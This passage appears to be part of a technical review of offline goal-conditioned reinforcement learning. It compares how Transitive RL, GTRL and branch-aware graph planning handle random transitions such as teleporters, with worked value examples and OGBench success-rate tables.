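Their example is a teleporter. From s, the only action leads to A or to B, each with probability ½. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99:

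| | Calculation | Value | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | 0.99² | 0.980 | 2 steps |
| True value | ½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ | 0.938 | 6.4 steps |

Suppose the agent could also walk safely to the goal in five steps, for a value of 0.951. Walking is the better choice, but an agent that follows the rule takes the teleporter.

The proposition applies to a strict maximum. Transitive RL uses an expectile, which overestimates less. If the targets 0.980 and 0.895 came up equally often, it would settle at about 0.955, or 4.6 steps. But the expectile doesn't help if the agent can never reach the goal from B. The true value is then 0.490, equivalent to 71 steps. Recordings that went to B never contain the goal, so hindsight relabeling never pairs s with g in them. Every target for the pair comes from a recording that went to A, so even plain averaging gives 0.980. The relabeled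 data in *Actionable Models* also lacked failures.

The error comes only from single steps whose outcome the agent cannot control. Joining two values does not cause it, because the inequality V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g) also holds for optimal values in random environments, so the product of two correct values never exceeds the correct V(s, g).

### Pairs without a target

The second proposition concerns which state-goal pairs receive updates. Because w must lie between s and g on one trajectory, Transitive RL computes targets only for in-trajectory pairs. If the values were stored in a table, every other pair would keep its initial value. In the ten-cell maze, this applies to 79 of the 90 pairs, including the four that need stitching.

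If a state-goal pair never receives an update, the network's value for it changes only because of what the network learns from other pairs. GTRL, like many such methods, passes its network's raw output through a logistic curve to get a value between 0 and 1. If the raw output for an unfamiliar pair stays near zero, the value is about 0.5, which at γ = 0.99 means the goal is about 69 steps away. Training does not correct this value if the goal is actually unreachable.

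The original Transitive RL experiments used recordings that mostly do not require stitching. When Chowdhury and colleagues ran the method on five stitching datasets, its average success rate was 9.8%, and only two of the nine other methods did worse.

### Averaging over a single step

GTRL adds the ordinary one-step target that joining halves was meant to replace. Half of the training goals come from the whole dataset. For these, the target is

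target for Q(s, a, g) = γ Q(s′, a′, g)

where s′ is the next recorded state and a′ the action recorded there. This needs no intermediate state, so every pair gets a target. The method fits these targets with κ = 0.5, which gives their average.

In the teleporter example, a goal drawn independently of the trajectory is paired both with recordings that went to A and with recordings that went to B. Their targets are 0.980 and 0.895, which average to the correct value of 0.938. If B is a dead end, bootstrapping lowers the values there towards zero, and the recordings that went to B then add the missing failures to the average.

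For in-trajectory goals, GTRL computes both the joined target and the one-step target, uses the larger one, and keeps κ at 0.7. These goals are still biased, because the recording had already taken its lucky or unlucky turn when relabeling chose the goal. To correct this, GTRL multiplies each example's weight by

h = Q(s, a, g) / (γ V(s′, g)),

the average prospect of reaching g after the action, divided by the prospect after the outcome that occurred. With correct values, h is 0.96 for recordings that went to A and 1.05 for those that went to B. In a deterministic world, it is always 1. GTRL limits h to between 0.5 and 2.

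The correction depends on the values it is supposed to correct. In the dead-end version, h should be 0.490 / 0.980 = 0.5 for recordings that went to A. If the network already values the pair at 0.980, h is 1 and changes nothing, so only the random goals can lower the value. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that h inherits the network's errors. Their third proposition is also fairly weak, because it places GTRL's final values between the value of the recorded behaviour and that of the luckiest route. The true optimum lies in the same range, so the proof does not rule out the full overestimate.

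Averaging can also make the value too low for goals the agent could reach, because it covers the recorded agent's choices as well as chance. Suppose many recordings pass through C in the ten-cell maze. Half turn down towards J, and half go on to D and never come back. For an agent at A with goal J, the one-step targets average the two continuations and give a value of 0.48. This corresponds to 73 steps, although the agent could turn down at C and arrive in four. The actions may still be ranked correctly despite the error in distance.

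### Results on 19 tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues used the OGBench variant with simplified goals and ran each method with four random seeds. The average success rates in percent are:

| Group of tasks | Tasks | Transitive RL | GTRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with random teleporters | 4 | 32.5 | 42.2 | 38.0 (GCIVL) |
| Stitching | 5 | 9.8 | 35.2 | 24.8 (quasimetric RL) |
| Standard deterministic tasks | 10 | 55.2 | 72.7 | 53.5 (GCIQL) |

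The largest gain over Transitive RL was on stitching, as expected if the missing targets were the problem. The teleporter mazes, which inspired the method, improved by only ten points and remain mostly unsolved. Quasimetric RL reached 84% in the large point maze with stitch data, where no other method passed 34%. Averaging over the recorded agent's choices could explain part of that gap, since quasimetric RL looks for the shortest chain instead.

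Some baselines look weak. Quasimetric RL scored 7% in the large point maze with navigate data, against 86% in OGBench's original comparison. Quasimetric RL's average on the deterministic tasks probably understates what it can do, and GTRL's lead on those tasks is less certain over other methods than over Transitive RL. GCIQL outscored GTRL with two cubes, 64% to 37%.

Removing the random goals lowered success on every task tested, by up to 60.6 points on deterministic tasks and up to 20.1 on those with teleporters. Always using the joined target for in-trajectory goals was almost as harmful. The reweighting helped on the tasks with teleporters and made little difference elsewhere.

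### Trajectories that succeeded by luck

Bae and colleagues study the same error in planning. They call it a path mirage when an agent treats a route as reliable because a few recorded trajectories reached the goal that way by luck. OGBench's teleporter mazes, which have two "black holes" as entrances and a dead end among the three exits, produce such trajectories. A graph planner that considers only distance sends the robot into a black hole, which succeeded about a third of the time in their tests.

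Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning, starts by finding places where the future is hard to predict. A network learns to predict the next five steps from each recorded state, outputting a mean and a spread for every action and state. The uncertainty of a state is

U(s_t) = H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + γ³H₃ + γ⁴H₄

where each H is the entropy of one predicted step, a measure of how widely the prediction spreads. Just before a teleporter, the next position could be any of three distant places, so the predicted spread is wide and the entropy high. The method takes the most uncertain states (the top 1% to 50%, depending on the dataset), groups them into 50 to 200 clusters, and uses one recorded state from each cluster as a landmark.

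High entropy can come from the recorded robots' choices as well as from randomness in the world. If some robots turned left at a junction and others turned right, the future is just as hard to predict as when the world is random, though a robot can choose its own turn. The landmarks therefore mark both kinds of branching, and the link weights have to distinguish them.

### A cost that covers every branch

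The planner first estimates the distance d from each landmark to the goal by adding up learned distances between neighbouring landmarks. If no path exists, d is infinite. The cost of going from landmark i to landmark j is then

average of max(0, d(k, g) − d(i, g))

over every place k that some recording reached after j. (Although the formula cuts costs off at zero, the paper's text describes negative costs for links that make reliable progress.)

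Suppose the robot is at a landmark 40 steps from the goal by the corridor, and a black hole is 3 steps away. One exit is 5 steps from the goal, one is 50 steps away, and the third is a dead end. These are the costs:

| Exit | Distance to the goal | Contribution to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Near the goal | 5 | 0 |
| Far from the goal | 50 | 10 |
| Dead end | infinite | infinite |

The link to the black hole gets an infinite cost, so the planner takes the corridor. Without the dead end, the cost would be 5. The cost also depends on the goal, so the planner still uses the teleporter for goals it can reach from every exit.

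The formula is strongly pessimistic, because a single recorded branch to a dead end makes the cost infinite, however rare the branch is. If the only route to a goal goes through a door that jams permanently once in a thousand attempts, one recorded jam removes that route. A dead end here is any place from which the landmark graph has no path to the goal, so the planner also avoids a place with a real exit if no recording used that exit.

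To train the value network, Bae and colleagues cut each trajectory wherever it passes from one cluster to another. They draw goals only from a window of three consecutive pieces, so the network has to estimate only short distances.

### Results in the teleporter mazes

Bae and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. GAS is a graph planner from 2025. The success rates are in percent:

| Dataset | HIQL | Contrastive RL | CGCIVL | GAS | Branch-aware planning |
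|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, navigate | 42 | 53 | 29 | 39 | 90 |
| Ant, stitch | 36 | 24 | 36 | 39 | 92 |
| Ant, explore | 34 | 20 | 53 | 32 | 93 |
| Point, navigate | 18 | 45 | 28 | 17 | 99 |
| Point, stitch | 34 | 44 | 37 | 6 | 98 |

On the navigate and stitch datasets of these mazes, branch-aware planning averaged 95% and GTRL averaged 42%. The comparison is loose because GTRL has no planner and used simplified goals, but the gap is large enough to suggest that correcting single steps was not enough.

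To see which parts of the method mattered, the team replaced them one at a time and averaged the results on the ant's navigate and stitch data:

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2 |
| Predicting one step instead of five | 86.7 |
| Value learning on whole trajectories | 84.4 |
| Randomly chosen landmarks | 69.4 |
| Learned value used directly as the distance to the goal | 46.8 |
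| Ordinary link cost | 44.3 |

The cost that covers every branch matters most, but it works only with distances built from short links, because the value network's estimates of long distances were too unreliable.

The team also varied the number of black holes from zero to four. On navigate data, HIQL did well with none but got sharply worse as the number rose, while branch-aware planning barely changed. On stitch data, HIQL failed without black holes and reached about 33% success with them. This gain came from luck, because the black holes teleported the robot to places it could not otherwise reach.

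The pessimism reduced scores only slightly in ordinary mazes. In the large ant maze, the method scored 90% on navigate data and 93% on stitch data, against 93% and 96% for GAS. In the manipulation scene with a drawer, a window and a cube, it reached 60%, well below LAVL's 88%. The published scores use the best settings found for each dataset. On the ant's navigate data, the expected score from a single trial of the settings is 65%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%, and reaching 80% took about 35 evaluations.

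### When random goals inflate values and when they correct them

Ke and colleagues argued that random goals carry inflated values into the rest of training. In GTRL, random goals lower inflated values, and removing them does great damage. The difference depends largely on how the learner combines targets.

With averaging, each round of updates discounts an unreachable goal's value a little further. Suppose that value is 0.5 across a whole region, with γ = 0.99, and the network's errors make the next-state values 0.45 and 0.55 equally often:

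| Regression | Combined next-state value | New value after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Average (κ = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| κ = 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.515 |
| κ = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.535 |

Either optimistic setting raises the value, because favouring the higher errors adds more than one step of discounting removes. GCIVL, the method Ke and colleagues tested, uses κ = 0.9. When Chowdhury and colleagues raised κ from 0.5 to 0.7 for random goals only, success fell by 40.2 points in the large humanoid maze and 25.3 in the large ant maze, both with navigate data, and by about nine points on the tasks with teleporters. The largest losses were in deterministic mazes, which have no lucky outcomes to favour, so the optimism was probably amplifying the network's own errors. However, Chowdhury and colleagues reported success rates for this ablation, not the values.

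Jeon and Lee use optimistic regression on random goals, and removing it lowered success. Their targets use the value n recorded steps ahead. With n = 25 and γ = 0.99, the discount is 0.778, and the κ = 0.7 row in the table would give 0.40 instead of 0.515, so the value would fall. Longer steps may therefore make optimism safer, but only in a predictable environment, because in a random one 25 recorded steps may include a lucky event that the agent cannot repeat.

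Averaging still cannot lower an inflated value at the last state of a trajectory, because that state has no target. Branch-aware planning avoids this problem by training only on nearby goals and using the planner for distant ones.

Training the policy on random goals seems to be harmful whichever regression is used. In the experiments in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, a perfect planner gave each policy nearby subgoals, which kept the task difficulty constant. Mixing unrelated states into the policy's training goals lowered success for every algorithm tested. It also made the policies react less to the goal, because an unrelated goal carries no information about why the recorded agent acted as it did. GTRL therefore trains its policy only on goals from the same trajectory, except on the stitching tasks, where half the goals are random.

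### Methods that assume a predictable world

Many of the remedies for inflated values assume, openly or in effect, that an action always has the same result. In a random world they treat chance in different ways:

| Method | How it values a random step |
|---|---|
| Quasimetric RL | as a step the agent can always take, if one recording shows it |
| GCIVL, and HIQL, CGCIVL and LAVL, which use its bootstrapping | with extra weight on the luckier outcomes |
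| Transitive RL | as a step the agent can always take |
| Jeon and Lee's method | with extra weight on lucky stretches of several steps |
| GCIQL and contrastive RL | by averaging over outcomes |
| GTRL | by averaging for random goals, with some optimism left for in-trajectory goals |
| Branch-aware planning | optimistically over short distances, then cautiously when planning |

HIQL shows how much the assumption can matter, reaching 91% in the ordinary large ant maze with navigate data but 42% in a teleporter maze of the same size. Averaging over outcomes was not enough to solve the teleporter mazes. GCIQL scored between 7% and 35% on the five datasets, and contrastive RL scored between 20% and 53%. Both also struggled in mazes without teleporters when the recordings were short, so their low scores here may be due more to long distances than to luck.
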